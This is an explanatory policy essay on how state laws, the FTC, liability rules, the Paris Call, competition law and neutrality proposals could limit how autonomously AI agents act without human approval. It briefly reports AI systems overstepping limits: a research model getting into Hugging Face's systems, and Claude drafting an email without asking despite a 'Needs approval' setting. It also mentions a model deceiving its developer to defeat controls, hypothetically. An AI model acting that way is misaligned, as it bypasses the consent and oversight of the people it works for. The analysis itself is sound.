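California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish risk assessments with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), contains the word "autonomy" once, in its definition of an AI model. The law does not require a person to approve an agent's actions.

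Lack of human supervision matters only within the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident can qualify if a model, "with no meaningful human oversight", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that stole $5,000 from each of 100,000 customers would do $500 million of damage, half the threshold, and everyday errors such as a wrong purchase or a deleted folder would do far less.

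SB 53 could still restrain agents indirectly, because it makes developers keep their own promises. Suppose OpenAI's framework said that its research agents needed a person's approval before using the internet. OpenAI could then be fined for ignoring the rule. But OpenAI would have to choose to adopt the rule in the first place, and it could drop it later if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

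SB 53 comes closest to regulating agent autonomy in its rules for developers' own labs, where developers also gain most from letting agents run unsupervised. The frameworks it requires must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The duty to report incidents is narrower. No deaths or injuries were reported when OpenAI's research model got into Hugging Face's systems in July, so the law probably required a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe by doing so.

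The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act does not apply to companies that only use other firms' models or build on them. It covers OpenAI, but not a company like HubSpot that only decides how often an agent running on OpenAI's models has to ask for approval.

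Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The pre-signature text in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a framework covering the required topics and follows it, so a developer that never promised human approval could pass easily while its agents ran unsupervised.

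The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At October's run rate, Anthropic took in that much about every six and a half minutes. If a rule on approvals reduced its sales by 1%, the company would lose about $810 million a year in revenue. Bad publicity from a violation might worry it more than the fine.

### How companies influence the rules

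Concentration also makes it easier for companies to fight a rule. Suppose that requiring approval for payments would cost three developers $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $300 million. But each company would have good reason to spend millions opposing the rule, while hardly anyone would take the time to defend it for the sake of $10.

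Both of the earlier laws became weaker before reaching their final form. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a milder version of the RAISE Act than the legislature had passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

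A draft of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not. A later analysis from the California Legislature lists further changes. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and developers could send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments instead of publishing the assessments.

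Legislators can have their own reasons for softening a bill, so the companies may not be responsible for every change. Illinois adopted audits after California dropped them, so the industry does not always get its way. But a rule about approvals would threaten the companies' income more directly than an audit, and Anthropic has already advised policymakers against requiring approval for every action.

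### Consumer protection and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use the US consumer protection law it already enforces to address agents' autonomy, without a new statute. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wanted records on safety incidents, privacy policies and "autonomous AI risks", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

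The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A company might deceive customers if it said its agent would ask before acting and the agent did not. In Michael and Roesner's test, Claude created an email draft without asking, although they had chosen "Needs approval". The agency could investigate that kind of mismatch. A company could avoid such a case by making its agent ask, but it could also do so by promising less.

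The ban on unfair practices reaches further, covering substantial injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh them. A default that let an agent spend money before its user had found the relevant setting might count as unfair. The ban is the most direct way to apply existing American law to the defaults of consumer agents. So far, though, the FTC has only gathered evidence, and it may focus more on privacy or hacking.

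Lawsuits by people harmed by agents are another route. New York's RAISE Act does not itself give them a right to sue, and it leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible. But it keeps other legal duties in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary claim, such as one for negligence.

Under liability, lawmakers do not have to decide which steps need a person's approval. The developer compares the cost of preventing harm with the share of that harm it would have to pay for. Suppose an agent makes a million payments a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at a cost of $200 per error, for a total of $200,000. Approval prompts would prevent half of this harm but cost the developer $60,000 in lost sales. If the developer pays for all the harm, the prompts reduce its liability by $100,000, so it adds them. If a court splits the bill equally between the developer and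 a downstream builder, the prompts reduce the developer's liability by only $50,000, so it leaves them out.

Liability does not favour human approval over other precautions, however. Suppose an AI reviewer would prevent 80% of the harm for $30,000. A developer liable for all the harm would gain a net $130,000 from the reviewer, compared with $40,000 from approval prompts. Once the reviewer was working, prompts that caught half the remaining errors would save only $20,000, which is less than they cost, so the developer would not add them. Lawsuits could therefore make agents both safer and more autonomous. That would satisfy people who worry about accidents, but not people who want humans to keep making the decisions.

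A developer might also add approval prompts to protect itself, because a user who clicked "approve" looks partly to blame when something goes wrong. The agent would then ask for permission more often, but users who approve without reading would have no more control than before.

### The Paris Call and deals between rivals

On 9 November 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), mentions autonomy more directly than the state laws do. The signatories promise to share information about serious incidents and to create a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, including "risks arising from growing autonomy". The developers also promise to support outside evaluation where "appropriate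 and proportionate to the risk".

The Paris Call's most concrete promise is that developers will have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is valuable in an emergency but compatible with the highest level of autonomy, L5, since the observer of an L5 agent can also switch it off. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

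OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Even if the Call had required agents to ask before every payment, builders could have switched to Google's Gemini and consumers to Meta's Muse.

Companies that made a stricter agreement among themselves might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Authorities have good reason to be suspicious, because such limits can raise profits. In the earlier demand example, three rivals sell 60 units of agent work at a price of 40 and make a total profit of 1,200. If they agreed to sell only 40 units for the sake of safety, the price would rise to 60 and their profits to 1,600. A safety motive may not protect them, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a public safety defence from a society of engineers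 that had banned competitive bidding by its members.

Sharing incident reports and test methods is less risky, and much of the Paris Call concerns this kind of sharing. A statute also avoids most of the risk, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Legislation is therefore a safer way than private agreement to get the joint restraint some developers say they want.

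### The case for spreading control

Others object to leaving so much power with a few companies, however well governments supervise them. On 10 August, Zuckerberg published *The Future Is for Everyone*, an essay on Meta's aim of personal superintelligence (ThePrint). He found it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is too dangerous for anything but "an extreme concentration of power" (quoted in Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

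Zuckerberg argues that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so their success would shift power from individuals to institutions. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, the same day as the essay. Zuckerberg also defended distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. This helps followers catch up, so it weakens the leaders' control of the chokepoint.

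This plan would promote autonomy, because Meta cannot take back a model that people have downloaded or make agents built on it ask for approval. Zuckerberg also wants personal agents to have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see the user's information, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That would protect users from Meta but also make it harder for the company to notice an agent doing harm.

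Zuckerberg has a commercial interest in the argument, because Meta's models have struggled to keep up with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agreed with him that open-source AI is important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the choice between a small elite and Meta false, because governments could also require audits, impose liability or regulate high-risk uses. Governments could take these measures even if there were many suppliers, though enforcement would be harder.

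Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and of Perplexity, accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects to private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company was wrong to assume that the decision was its to make. The same objection applies to a developer that decides how much everyone's agents may do, even if it decides cautiously.

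He proposes an open research commons, with enough computing power and funding for independent scientists to work at the frontier. More outside researchers could then find and publish dangerous flaws in agents, which might lead to better-founded limits. He does not expect the commons to match the largest labs' budgets.

If it did produce an equally good model, restraint would become less likely. In the earlier calculation with *p* = 0.3, the chance that every supplier restrains falls from 2.7% with three independent suppliers to 0.8% with four. That loss is small because restraint was already unlikely. The loss would be much larger if a law had already bound the first three and the fourth was exempt. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

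### What a duty to serve would cost

Neutrality rules would leave the models with a few companies but limit how those companies treat their customers. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose banning "unjust discrimination in pricing, speed, or quality of service". Under this ban, a developer could not cut off a customer for competing with it, or slow down rivals' products while favouring its own. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare the rule to the duties that American law placed on railways and telephone companies.

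Their main example is Windsurf, a coding agent that competed with Claude Code. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Windsurf could not have kept its access by making its agent less autonomous, and the same was true of Cursor a year later. Refusals of this kind do not restrain autonomy, so a rule against them would do little harm.

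A duty to serve everyone would prevent a developer from refusing service on safety grounds. If a builder sold an agent that deleted customers' files without asking, and would not change it, the developer would have to keep supplying the model. Railways have faced this problem under a similar duty. In 2009 the US rail regulator ruled that Union Pacific had to quote rates for carrying chlorine, a toxic gas, on long routes that the company wanted to avoid.

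Ramzanali and Wheeler do not propose an exemption for safety, though the word "unjust" might leave room for one. A neutrality rule with no such exemption would remove the power on which the chokepoint argument depends, but a broad exemption would let a developer call any refusal a safety decision. OpenAI, for example, mentioned "safety at scale" in its notice about Cursor, although its stated complaint was about the new owner.

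A narrower exemption could let a developer refuse a builder only for breaking a rule that the developer's own agents also follow. If OpenAI wanted Cursor's agent to ask before deleting files, Codex would have to ask too. Developers would probably impose fewer conditions, because they could no longer use them to handicap competitors.
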